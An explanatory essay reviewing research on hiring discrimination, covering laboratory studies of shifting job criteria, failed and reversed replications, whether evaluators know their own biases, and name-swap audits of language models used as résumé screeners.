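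Even an accurate survey of attitudes would not reveal why an employer rejected a particular applicant. The interviewers asked about Chad, not about the man who had applied months earlier. Employers' general opinions about a group also do not reliably predict whom they will hire. Pager and colleagues cite Philip Moss and Chris Tilly's puzzling finding that employers who openly criticised Black workers' skills were two to four times more likely to hire a Black worker, even after adjusting for the firm's size, starting wage and location.

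The New York notes come closer to recording reasons for actual decisions, but they begin when the applicant walks in. The sales employer may have thought experience was essential until he met someone he liked, or he may never have cared much about it and used it as an excuse to turn Joe away. To tell which is true, researchers would need to know how much experience mattered to him before he met any of the applicants.

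## Laboratory hirers who changed the qualifications they called important

The New York testers could not tell how much experience had mattered to the sales employer before he rejected Joe for lacking it. In a laboratory, researchers can measure how much weight people give a qualification by changing which applicant has it. Several such experiments suggest that people use constructed criteria, which are job requirements they treat as more or less important to suit the candidate they prefer.

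Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, asked participants to choose between two job candidates, one with more education and the other with more experience. The better educated candidate was a man for some participants and a woman for others. Participants tended to prefer the man and to call whichever qualification he had more of the more important one.

Someone who values education can choose an educated man for that reason and sincerely say so. But the researchers decided which candidate had more education, so the share of participants who value education should be about the same in both versions. If fewer participants cite education when the woman has more of it, her sex has affected the reasons they give, even if nobody mentions it.

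In six studies by Norton and colleagues, people justified their choices by inflating the value of the preferred candidate's qualifications. The researchers call this casuistry, an old word for clever but unsound reasoning, and argue that it lets people appear unbiased to themselves as well as to others. The studies covered hiring and college admissions, sex and race, and cases where participants favoured a group other than their own.

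In a related study published in 2002, Gordon Hodson, John Dovidio and Samuel Gaertner asked white students to assess college applicants who had either good grades and poor test scores or the reverse. When the applicant was Black, students who scored higher on a measure of prejudice gave more weight to whichever credential was weaker.

When people cite whichever qualification favors the candidate they prefer, that reason may be only an excuse. Someone who likes the man better and has to explain the choice will naturally look for something he has and the woman lacks. In that case, taking away the excuse would not change the preference. Alternatively, people might adjust their criteria while they are deciding, and the adjustment might help the man win. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have to control when people settle on their criteria.

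### The education of a police chief

*Constructed Criteria* (2005), by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, reports three experiments. In the first, 73 participants assessed an applicant for the job of police chief. Each read about either a man or a woman, who was either streetwise with little formal education or well educated but less streetwise. Participants also rated how important various qualifications were for the job.

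Participants rated the importance of education at 8.27 on average when the male applicant was well educated and at 7.07 when he was not. They made no such adjustment for the woman. The standard therefore favoured the man whichever set of credentials he had.

Participants saw the man and the woman as having the same strengths, but changed their view of what the job required. Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020) explain in *Creative destruction in science* that if participants had simply applied a stereotype to the applicant, they should have thought the woman less tough than a man with the same description.

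If the researchers divided the participants evenly, only about 18 people assessed each version. With two groups of that size, a difference has to reach about two-thirds of a standard deviation to be statistically significant. Experiments this small miss most modest effects, and the effects they do detect tend to look larger than they are.

In the second experiment, 112 participants considered applicants for a post in women's studies. This time they favoured the woman, and treated whichever credentials she had as the important ones for the job. This suggests that people shift their criteria to favour whichever sex they associate with the job, which is not always men.

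### Choosing the criteria first

The third experiment, with 117 participants, tested whether shifting the criteria helped cause the preference. Uhlmann and Cohen had some participants commit to their hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex. Men who did not commit in advance preferred the male applicant, but this preference disappeared among men who did.

The result suggests that changing the criteria was part of how the men reached their decision. If the criteria had been only an excuse, men who could no longer adjust them should still have preferred the male applicant. The result is not conclusive, because thinking about the criteria first might also have made people more careful in general.

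A later experiment by the psychologist Charles Ebersole found a similar effect outside hiring. As Tierney and colleagues describe, participants judged scientific studies comparing day care with care at home. Some studies assigned children to a type of care at random, and others statistically matched similar children. Participants tended to reject the method of a study that contradicted their beliefs. That tendency disappeared when Ebersole asked them which method was more valid before showing them the results.

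Ebersole's data also bear on why people shift their standards. Some participants believed home care was better for children but used day care or expected to use it, so they had reason to hope that day care was just as good. An earlier, smaller study found that people in this position favoured whichever research method supported their hopes. In Ebersole's larger sample, they favoured the method that supported their beliefs. If hiring works the same way, an evaluator might adjust the criteria because they expect a man to do the job better, not because they want a man to get it. Shifting criteria would then not have to involve hostility or a deliberate cover-up, though applying findings about child care research to hiring is a considerable leap.

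Evaluators who commit in advance to how much education counts can't change its weight after seeing who has it, but they can still judge the same degree as more impressive on a man's résumé.

### A larger test that favoured women

Tierney and colleagues repeated the police chief experiment with a much larger sample, added materials from a 2007 follow-up by Uhlmann and Cohen, and registered their predictions in advance. Uhlmann was on the new team, so a different result is harder to blame on researchers who misunderstood the original method or wanted the replication to fail.

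The original result did not replicate. Men who evaluated the applicants now favoured the woman, and women had no consistent preference. Before releasing the results, the researchers asked 194 other scientists to predict them. The table gives the predictions and outcomes as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Positive numbers indicate a preference for the male applicant.

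| | Average prediction | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| **Male evaluators** | 0.357 | −0.128 |
| **Female evaluators** | 0.110 | 0.018 |

Of the 194 forecasters, 184 wrongly predicted that male evaluators would discriminate against women. The men slightly favored women instead. With a *d* of 0.128, a randomly chosen man's rating of the female applicant would be higher than another randomly chosen man's rating of the male applicant about 54% of the time.

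Overall, participants did not change how important they considered each qualification to suit either sex, nor did they perceive the male and female applicants differently. Participants who considered themselves especially objective did shift the criteria, but in favour of women, the opposite of the original pattern. This subgroup result is weaker evidence than an overall shift would have been, because the researchers examined many relationships and some will look meaningful by chance.

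One possible explanation is that participants recognised the purpose of the experiment. Those who had taken part in a similar study were more likely to favour women, as were those who strongly rejected sexist beliefs. Some participants may therefore have been trying not to look sexist, while others may have sincerely wanted to help women in a male-dominated field.

Tierney and colleagues think the first explanation fits somewhat better. Earlier research found that men worry more than women about appearing sexist but are less supportive of feminism and #MeToo. If ideology were the main cause, female evaluators should have favoured women at least as strongly as male evaluators did.

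The researchers also threatened some participants' self-image and boosted that of others, and the results complicate this account. Threatened men became less favourable to the female applicant, though they did not favour the man. The researchers suggest that a wish to avoid looking sexist may compete with a need to protect one's self-esteem, but they call this idea highly speculative.

If participants did guess the purpose, the experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary hiring, where employers do not know that anyone is testing them. The earlier experiments would also be in doubt, since people's choices in a laboratory may depend on what they think the researcher wants to see. Still, the change in direction roughly matches the field evidence from correspondence audits, in which employers used to penalise women on average but no longer do.

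An evaluator might choose a woman for police chief to avoid looking sexist, but explain the choice by saying that communication skills are essential for the job. This evaluator has left out the applicant's sex just as much as one who favours a man and praises his toughness.

### John and Jennifer

Something similar happened to a better known laboratory result. In *Science faculty's subtle gender biases favor male students*, Moss-Racusin, Dovidio and colleagues (2012) asked 127 biology, chemistry and physics professors to assess a student applying to manage a laboratory. Everyone received the same application, but about half saw the name John on it and the rest saw Jennifer. The professors believed the student would receive their feedback.

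The researchers made the applicant good but not outstanding, to leave room for different opinions. Professors rated competence, how likely they would be to hire the student, and how much mentoring they would offer, on scales from 1 to 7. They also chose a starting salary between $15,000 and $50,000.

| | John, rated by men | John, rated by women | Jennifer, rated by men | Jennifer, rated by women | Effect size (*d*) |
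|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competence** | 4.01 | 4.10 | 3.33 | 3.32 | 0.71 |
| **Hireability** | 3.74 | 3.92 | 2.96 | 2.84 | 0.75 |
| **Mentoring** | 4.74 | 4.73 | 4.00 | 3.91 | 0.67 |
| **Salary** | $30,521 | $29,333 | $27,111 | $25,000 | 0.60 |

The average salary offer was about 12% lower for Jennifer than for John. Male and female professors did not differ significantly in how they treated the two applicants, and the professors' age, field and tenure status made no difference either. The professors reported liking Jennifer more than John, so simple dislike of women does not explain the ratings.

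This bias would work differently from the bias in the police chief experiment, where participants agreed about the applicant's qualities but changed how important they considered them. The professors read the same record but came to different views of how competent the student was. A professor who turned Jennifer down and cited her competence might be sincere, but her name would have influenced the professor's impression of her competence.

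Moss-Racusin and colleagues argue that the lower competence ratings explain why professors were less willing to hire Jennifer. To test this, they estimated the link between the applicant's sex and hireability before and after adjusting for rated competence. On a standardised scale, the link shrank from −0.35 to −0.10 and was no longer statistically significant.

Adjusting for perceived competence does not show which judgement came first. A professor who did not want to hire Jennifer could have lowered her competence rating to match, and the statistics would look much the same. The competence measure in this analysis also included the salary offer, which is closer to a decision than to a reason for one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the name affected the professors' judgements than that they rejected her because they thought she was less competent.

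### The result in reverse

In *Are STEM Faculty Biased Against Female Applicants?*, Honeycutt, Lewis and colleagues ran the experiment three more times with the same application materials. Jussim (2025), in *REVERSAL*, reports that about 1,100 professors from 55 institutions took part, compared with 127 from six universities in the original. Jussim co-authored the replication and is a harsh critic of the 2012 study and its influence on policy.

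The team used two safeguards against their own bias. Before they collected any data, the journal *Meta-Psychology* reviewed their plan and agreed to publish the results. The four researchers also began with different expectations. According to Jussim, Akeela Careem and Neil Lewis expected to find a bias against women, though probably smaller than in the original study. Nathan Honeycutt expected the result not to replicate, and Jussim thought anything from a small bias against men to a moderate bias against women was possible.

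In all three experiments, professors rated Jennifer more favourably than John, though the effects were smaller than those in the original study. The choice of disciplines is unlikely to explain the reversal, because it appeared both in the experiment that covered the same three sciences as the original and in the two that covered technology, engineering and mathematics. Payment is also an unlikely explanation, because the researchers paid the professors in only two of the three experiments.

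The small size of the original sample, which Jussim emphasises, is a good reason to doubt the exact size of the effect, but it does not easily explain a complete reversal. If professors had no preference, a difference in hireability as large as the one in 2012 would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 experiments of that size. Something other than random variation in who took part probably contributed to the reversal.

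The professors or their views may have changed in the decade between the original study and the replications. The original study also became famous, with more than 4,500 citations by June 2025, and the replications used the same names and materials. Some professors may have recognised the exercise, or at least known that researchers had accused people like them of bias. That would fit the police chief replication, in which people with experience of similar studies favoured women. The replications cannot separate a real change in professors' preferences from a change in how they respond to such tests.

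Professors who scored higher on a questionnaire about sexist attitudes rated Jennifer lower, as in the original study. But the average bias now favoured Jennifer instead of the other applicant, so the high scorers treated the two most equally and the low scorers favoured Jennifer most.

Several other experiments on academic hiring have found a preference for women. *More Evidence of Biases Against Men than Against Women in Faculty Hiring*, another of Jussim's articles, lists a Nordic experiment in which 775 participants rated women's CVs higher for both competence and hireability. It also cites a 2021 study by Henningsen, Horvath and Jonas, whose 481 evaluators considered the female applicant more hireable.

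Wendy Williams and Stephen Ceci found that academics preferred women to equally qualified men for professorships when both applicants were outstanding. They report in *Women have substantial advantage in STEM faculty hiring* that women did not have this advantage over more accomplished men. Honeycutt and colleagues also found a preference for Jennifer in their replications, which used the same middling application as the 2012 study. This result counts against the idea that evaluators are biased against women only when the applicant is mediocre and there is more room for interpretation.

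Preferences may also depend on what evaluators think their institution expects. *Reversing Bias Rather Than Eliminating It* discusses work by Wu and Dasgupta, who found that academics favoured Black and female candidates. They warn that this may no longer hold, because they ran their studies before the US government's 2025 executive orders turned universities away from discussing diversity in hiring. A laboratory result for one sex or race in one decade is therefore a poor guide to the direction of bias in another, though the field evidence for race is more consistent.

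### When the choice hides the motive

If people use acceptable criteria to justify biased choices, they should discriminate more when such criteria are available. Kai Barron and colleagues tested this in *Explicit and Implicit Belief-Based Gender Discrimination* (2025), using a hiring experiment designed to rule out dislike of women as an explanation. In some choices, picking the man would clearly reveal a belief that men perform better, while in others the candidates' qualifications made the motive unclear.

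Some participants discriminated against women even when the choice exposed their belief, while others did so only when their motive was harder to see. An evaluator in the second group would pass a test in which the candidates differ only by sex, but might still discriminate when candidates have different strengths, as real applicants usually do.

This supports part of Norton and colleagues' account, since a mixture of qualifications seems to let some people justify a biased choice. But it concerns only which candidate people chose, so it doesn't establish that they changed their view of what the job required. The direct evidence that people change their criteria still comes mainly from the casuistry studies and Uhlmann and Cohen's three small experiments, and the much larger repeat of the police chief experiment found no overall shift.

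## Whether hirers know what swayed them

People who adjust a job's requirements to suit an applicant may know they are doing it, or may sincerely believe that the requirements led them to that applicant. Researchers can investigate this by asking people to rate an applicant and then say how much each factor counted. Lindner, Graser and Nosek (2014) did this with age in *Age-Based Hiring Discrimination as a Function of Equity Norms and Self-Perceived Objectivity*. They did not study race or sex, and people may find it easier to admit that age mattered than that race did.

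About 1,590 volunteers from a research website rated a man who had applied to be marketing manager at a trendy company. Some read that he was 31 and others that he was 54. They all saw the same work experience and education, along with one of four randomly assigned sets of comments from his referees, each mixing praise with mild criticism. They rated how successful he would be, how well he would fit and whether the company should hire him, on scales from 1 to 6, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. Participants then rated how important each of nine factors had been to their decision, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (essential). The factors included expertise, creativity, leadership skills and age.

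Before the hiring exercise, one group answered five questions about how objective they were, and another answered five questions about whether they were sometimes biased. A control group answered one of these questionnaires after the exercise. In every group, some participants' instructions ended with a reminder that hiring managers must obey laws against discrimination on grounds including age, race and sex.

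### Feeling objective

The questionnaire about objectivity came from a 2007 study by Uhlmann and Cohen, *"I think it, therefore it's true"*. According to Lindner and colleagues, people in that study who had just affirmed their own objectivity discriminated more against women in a hiring exercise. The effect appeared among people who held strong gender stereotypes and those the researchers had subtly exposed to such stereotypes. The proposed explanation is that people who feel objective trust whatever comes to mind, including a stereotype. Lindner and colleagues expected questions about bias to have the opposite effect.

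| Average hiring rating | Applicant aged 31 | Applicant aged 54 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Control group** | 4.00 | 4.07 | −0.07 |
| **Asked about objectivity first** | 4.23 | 3.95 | 0.28 |
| **Asked about bias first** | 4.18 | 3.97 | 0.21 |
| **All participants** | 4.14 | 4.00 | 0.14 |

The control group had no significant preference, but both other groups preferred the younger man. If the questionnaires had no effect, the gap would vary this much between groups only about one time in a hundred.

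The questions about bias may have backfired because people rejected the suggestion that they could be biased. About 96% of participants agreed at least slightly that they were objective, but only 47% that they could be biased. Lindner and colleagues think that both questionnaires therefore made people more confident in their own judgement. But they offered this explanation after seeing the results, and people who answered the objectivity questions before the exercise rated themselves no more objective than those who answered afterwards. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that the questionnaires increased age bias than it gives for this explanation.

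### What the reminder of the law changed

On average, participants rated the importance of age at 2.9 and of expertise at 5.7. Those who saw the legal reminder rated age as less important and expertise as more important than those who did not. But the reminder did not narrow the gap in hiring ratings between the younger and older man. It raised the average rating for both, from 4.01 to 4.13. The reminder therefore made participants' accounts of their decisions sound fairer, with no sign that it made the decisions fairer. The same could happen when researchers give language models anti-bias prompts.

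Lindner and colleagues interpret this as a form of casuistry, like the inflated qualifications in the studies by Norton and colleagues. They think that the reminder made people want to be fair, but that people could not detect or correct their bias and instead came to believe they had relied on expertise. They conclude that measures that depend only on good intentions may not work.

The detailed results fit this interpretation less well. The reminder clearly raised the importance of expertise only in the control group, by about a third of a standard deviation. That group showed no preference for the younger man, so on average they had no age bias to justify. They may instead have paid more attention to expertise because the reminder implied they should. The researchers did not vary the applicant's expertise separately, so they could not check how much it actually affected anyone's rating.

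The experiment also cannot rule out that the reminder reduced age bias. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests the reminder could have narrowed or widened the gap by up to 0.2 points without being detected, which is more than the entire average gap of 0.14.

Participants acknowledged some influence of age, rating it as more important when the applicant was 54 than when he was 31. An average importance rating of 2.9 out of 7 may even be reasonable for a factor that changed ratings by 0.14 points on a six-point scale.

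The two groups that favoured the younger man provide better evidence that people misjudged the influence of age. Both rated age as slightly less important than the control group did, although the difference was just short of statistical significance for the group asked about objectivity. If people could accurately report how much age affected them, these two groups should have rated it as more important. But people in the control group may have noticed the applicant's age, worried about it and corrected for it. Age would then have been important to their thinking even though there was no gap between their ratings of the younger and older man.

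### Working out a reason afterwards

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argue that people usually have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked for a reason, people work out what would plausibly cause such a judgement, much as they would if explaining someone else's. Their explanation is right only when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

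In one of their demonstrations, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers asked directly.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe a hiring experiment that Nisbett ran with a colleague named Bellows. Unlike the age experiment, it measured the actual effect of every factor that participants had to assess. Women read a long application for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers independently varied five details:

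- whether the application described the applicant as attractive
- whether it described an excellent academic record
- whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk
- whether she had been in a serious car accident
- whether the participant expected to meet her.

Participants judged how much they liked the applicant, and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed. They then reported how each detail had affected each judgement. Other people, called observers, never saw the application but guessed how such details would affect their own judgements.

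The table gives the correlations, where 1 means two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judgement | Participants' reports and actual effects | Participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Intelligence** | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| **Liking** | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| **Sympathy** | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| **Flexibility** | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants accurately reported what had influenced their judgements of intelligence, where most people share ideas about what ought to count. The observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98 between their guesses and the actual effects. For the other three judgements, the participants' reports had little relation to what had influenced them, but still closely resembled the observers' guesses. Participants seemed to know no more about the causes of their judgements than the observers did.

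Nisbett and Wilson propose a demanding test of awareness. People's reports must be more accurate than the guesses of observers who have only a general description of the situation. By this standard, even an employer who correctly admits that race affected a decision might not have observed its influence, and could just be applying a general belief that race affects hiring.

The evidence from this experiment is weaker than the correlations make it look. Each correlation rests on only five details. The researchers also compared average reports with average effects, which could hide individuals who understood their own judgements well. A later reanalysis found clear evidence that participants had some access to their mental processes. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people in some of their studies may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish.

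The theory also doesn't fully explain why people don't mention race or sex. Few people would think of a stocking's position as a reason for liking it, but many know that employers can discriminate. If people explained their decisions by asking what usually influences hiring, we might expect them to mention race fairly often. Lindner and colleagues cite research on the "bias blind spot", people's tendency to think their own judgements are less biased than other people's. Someone with this blind spot could believe that discrimination is common and still not mention it when explaining their own decisions.

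### Predicting one's own test results

Much of the evidence that people do know their biases comes from the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed sorting task. People are typically slower and make more errors when the required pairings go against their associations, for example when they must group Black faces with pleasant words. Psychologists have often described the results as unconscious bias, partly because many people are surprised by their scores.

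In a 2014 study, Adam Hahn and colleagues asked people to predict their IAT results for five pairs of social groups. *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) pooled 17 repetitions of this experiment and found an average correlation of 0.56 between a person's predictions and results, after statistical correction. The correlation was 0.61 in laboratory studies and 0.37 online. People could often tell which tests would reveal their stronger and weaker preferences, but these correlations don't show that they knew how large each preference was. That may explain some of the surprise at IAT results, since people who expect a mild preference can be startled when the website labels it strong.

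A similar experiment on gender stereotypes comes closer to meeting Nisbett and Wilson's standard. Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, found that people's predictions of their own results were more accurate than predictions made by random other participants. Shared knowledge of stereotypes therefore could not explain all of their accuracy.

People might still be inferring their associations from other things they know about themselves, such as the opinions they openly hold. Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris tested this in *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes* by giving 4,448 participants new attitudes instead of asking about familiar groups. They tried to push each person's implicit and openly stated attitudes in opposite directions, so that the stated attitude would be a misleading guide to the implicit one. Participants' predictions of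 their implicit attitudes then either had no relationship to the results or were accurate only for people whose two attitudes still matched. This suggests that successful predictions rely largely on inference, although people may know attitudes they have held for years better than ones acquired in an experiment.

Neither set of findings shows whether employers know what affected a hiring decision. In *Implicit Bias ≠ Bias on Implicit Measures*, Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick define bias as implicit when people are unaware that a social cue, such as race or gender, affected their behaviour. A person can know that they associate men with leadership and not notice that the association raised a particular applicant's rating. The bias in that rating would be implicit by this definition, even if the person could have predicted their IAT score perfectly.

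### Reluctance to admit a bias

People who know about a bias may keep quiet about it to think well of themselves or to avoid being held responsible. Gawronski and colleagues review evidence that IAT results match openly stated attitudes quite closely among people who make little effort to control prejudiced reactions, but are almost unrelated to them among people who try hard. Ignorance does not easily explain this difference, because it should leave both groups equally unable to report their biases.

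People can also become more willing to admit a bias. Hahn and Gawronski tested ways of encouraging this in the six studies of *Facing one's implicit biases*, including asking participants to predict their reactions to pictures of minority groups on future IATs. In the three studies that measured whether participants acknowledged being racially biased, those who made these predictions became more likely to do so. Some may have already known about their bias and become more willing to admit it, while others may have paid attention to their reactions for the first time. The task may also have led participants to think the researchers expected an admission.

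An employer's failure to mention race is weak evidence that they were unaware of its influence. Lindner and colleagues' results have the same limitation, because participants who saw a reminder of anti-discrimination law had an obvious reason to play down how much age mattered.

### Telling ignorance from concealment

Gawronski and colleagues suggest separating the two by studying people who strongly want to avoid bias and can correct for it. If race still affects their decisions, they probably do not know it, because otherwise they would have prevented it. In a hiring experiment, the participants might be experienced recruiters who are committed to equal treatment, have plenty of time, and can revise their ratings.

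Making sure people can correct the bias is the difficult part. Lindner and colleagues cite a theory that people can do this only if they know a bias could affect them, want to correct it, know how large it is, and have enough mental control to adjust. A recruiter who knows that an applicant's age is affecting their judgement might underestimate the effect and correct too little. They would then seem unaware of the bias even though they were partly aware of it. A legal reminder may motivate people more, but it doesn't tell them how much to adjust their ratings.

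Researchers could also vary how much recruiters gain from being honest. They would first measure each recruiter's bias by assigning names at random to many applications. Some recruiters would then explain their decisions in a signed statement to their employer. Others would privately estimate how much the names had affected them, and earn more money for a more accurate estimate. Observers would make the same estimate from a description of the task.

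If the recruiters' private, paid estimates were more accurate than both their signed statements and the observers' guesses, that would suggest they knew something about their bias and hid it from their employers. If those estimates were no better than the observers' guesses, it would be more likely that the recruiters were unaware of their bias.

This design would measure bias better in groups of recruiters than in individual recruiters. Suppose a recruiter rated 100 applications from each of two groups of applicants, and the ratings varied as much as in the age experiment. The typical random error in that recruiter's measured bias would be about 0.14 points, as large as the average age gap that Lindner and colleagues found. Rating more applications would reduce the error, but would also give the recruiter more chances to guess what the researchers were testing.

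## Name-swap tests of language models as résumé screeners

Unlike a recruiter, a language model has no record of earlier applications when it judges a new one, unless they are in the prompt. Researchers can therefore repeat a name swap on the same model thousands of times, using two applications that are identical except for the name.

Testing one model with one prompt shows only how that model responds to that prompt, even across thousands of answers. Kline and colleagues tested 108 companies, so their average describes many employers. A model's gap may change when researchers reword the prompt, and other models may have different gaps. These tests also leave out the software around the model and the recruiter who reads its output, so a gap in a test does not establish adverse impact in a deployed hiring tool.

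Researchers also have to choose what to ask the model for. An employer either replies to an application or doesn't, but a model can give a yes or no, a score, or a choice between candidates. The same model can give different results depending on the format.

### Two kinds of model in 2024

In 2024, Gaebler and colleagues had chat models assess 801 applications for teaching jobs in Texas. They found moderate gaps by race and gender, which changed little when they varied the application materials or the framing of the task. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models* reports that the models rated women and people of colour above white men.

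Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan instead tested text-matching models, which convert a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A screening program can use these models to rank résumés by how closely their numbers match those of a job listing. The applicant's name is part of the text, so it shifts the numbers slightly and can move a résumé up or down the ranking. The researchers varied 120 first names associated with Black and white men and women, and had three models rank the résumés against more than 500 real job listings in nine occupations (University of Washington, 2024).

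Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* reports 27 comparisons between men's and women's names, one for each combination of three models and nine occupations. The models favored men's names in 51.9% of these comparisons and women's names in 11.1%, with no difference in the rest. In the racial comparisons, they favored White-associated names in 85.1% and Black-associated names in 8.6%.

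These percentages are shares of comparisons, not of applicants. A model that selected white-named applicants only slightly more often in every occupation would still favor white names in nearly every comparison, so the 85.1% shows that the preference was consistent but not how large it was. A text-matching model also produces only a similarity score, without a verdict or explanation, so its results are a poor guide to how a chat model would judge the same résumés.

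### A gap of 1.92 points

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted the design of Kline and colleagues to fourteen chat models. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four candidates for each. Every candidate appeared once with a distinctively white name and once with a distinctively Black one. The researchers prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. They also switched off hidden reasoning in OpenAI's newer models, so the experiment produced decisions without stated reasons.

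The researchers set each model to always choose the most likely next piece of text, which should remove the randomness between runs. A discordant pair could still reflect an arbitrary reaction to a particular name, so they looked at how unevenly the pairs split.

For the gender test, they compared men's and women's names in 48,048 pairs per model. GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in nearly 95% of the pairs. It accepted only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827:

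selection gap = (1,750 − 827) / 48,048 = 1.92 percentage points

If sex made no difference, the 2,577 discordant pairs should have split into about 1,288 each way, and chance would typically move that number by only 25 or so. The actual count for men was about 461 higher. Gao and colleagues use McNemar's test, which turns the same comparison into a single figure. With *b* and *c* as the two counts of discordant pairs:

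χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (923 − 1)² / 2,577 ≈ 330

A figure above 3.84 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is 1.71 to 2.13 points.

The researchers showed GPT-3.5-turbo each candidate under two names. It accepted 91% of candidates, usually under both names. With only one name per candidate, they would have needed about three times as many decisions to measure the gap this precisely.

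GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, gave opposite answers in 3,422 pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but it did not consistently favour either sex. The pairs split 1,738 to 1,684, and chance could easily produce that gap of 0.11 points.

Gao and colleagues' calculations account for pairs that share an advertisement, but not for the thousands of pairs that share a name. If a model happened to give lower scores to résumés with two or three of the men's names, the result could look like a small preference for women in general. This matters most for the smallest gaps in the study, such as 0.18 points for Gemma-4-31B.

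### Later models mostly lean the other way

The table gives the gaps for eight of the models. A positive figure means that the model favoured white or male candidates.

| Model and release date | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023** | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| **Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024** | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| **GPT-4o-mini, July 2024** | −0.61 | −1.85 |
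| **Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024** | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| **Llama-3.3-70B, November 2024** | −0.16* | −0.53 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, August 2025** | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| **GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026** | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| **GLM-5.1, April 2026** | −1.60 | −0.67 |

*Not statistically significant.

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model with a significant preference for white candidates or for men. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black candidates and four had no clear preference. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender bias favoured women. Seven of the racial gaps and nine of the gender gaps remained significant after a correction for testing many models at once.

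Gaps of similar size in percentage points can differ in practice. GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap is about the same as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among large employers. But those employers contacted only about a quarter of applicants, while GPT-3.5-turbo accepted nearly everyone, so its gap is much smaller relative to the acceptance rate. The gap looks larger relative to the rejection rate, because the model rejected Black-named candidates about a quarter more often than white-named ones. Claude 3 Haiku accepted roughly 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio just below the threshold in the four-fifths rule of thumb.

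Bias can also depend on the combination of race and sex. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, by An, Huang and colleagues, tested models including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The researchers' summary for VoxDev, *AI in hiring*, describes about 361,000 invented résumés with randomly varied experience, education and skills. The models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men, even when the qualifications were identical. A test that averages over both sexes could miss the penalty for Black men, because an advantage for Black women would partly offset it.

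### Stated traits and pay offers

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations. They did not use names. Each résumé stated the candidate's sex and race, and whether the candidate reported a disability. The models chose between two candidates who also differed in their qualifications, and each model made 70,800 of these choices. The researchers then estimated how much weight each difference carried:

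log [P(choose i) / P(choose j)] = Σ weight × (difference between i and j)

The sum covers the demographic traits, the qualifications and the order of the two résumés. In the 20 models trained to follow instructions, being a woman had a weight of 0.119, being Black 0.079 and having a disability −0.066. If two candidates were otherwise identical, these weights would give a woman about a 53% chance of being selected over a man, a Black candidate about a 52% chance over a white one, and a disabled candidate about a 48% chance over a non-disabled one.

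Wang and colleagues compare the advantage for women to about one more year of education. The models gave a year of work experience more than four times the weight of a year of education, so the advantage was equivalent to less than three months of experience.

The models also gave some groups more credit for the same skills. A one-standard-deviation increase in general skills raised the log-odds of choosing a white man without a disability by 0.19, and the log-odds of choosing an otherwise similar woman by 0.32. This resembles constructed criteria, since the importance of a qualification depended on who had it. When a résumé had no work experience section, and so didn't show those skills, the advantage for women shrank and the penalty for disabled candidates grew.

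Unlike An and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found no significant interaction between race and sex. A Black woman's advantage was roughly the sum of the advantage for being Black and the advantage for being a woman. The two teams used different models, signalled race differently and asked different questions, so each result could be right for its own setting.

Language models can also favor women in hiring but men in pay. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave seven models 120 real résumés and asked separately how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay. Women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than men with identical résumés, but most of the models offered women less money. The overall pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar. The largest gap was in consulting, where Mistral offered women 89 cents for every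 dollar it offered men.

These results are for fairly old models, such as LLaMA 2 and GPT-4, because the paper grew out of a 2024 master's thesis. They still show why a hiring gap alone is not enough to conclude that a model treats women better overall.

### Opposite gaps in different occupations

An average across occupations can also hide gaps. In November 2026, researchers at Bocconi University published a study of how language models write and screen résumés in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six models generated 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the applicant's gender randomly assigned in the prompts. The study's registered plan, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024), also included a version that did not tell the model the applicant's gender.

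The average gap in screening scores was close to zero. But SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) quotes Carlos Carrasco Farré, an AI professor commenting on the study, as saying that the models penalised candidates whose gender was the minority in the occupation. A system can therefore look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation.

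The differences in scores were small, around 2.7% in the most segregated occupations. But in occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a woman was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening. A small difference in score can have this effect when many candidates are close to the cut-off.

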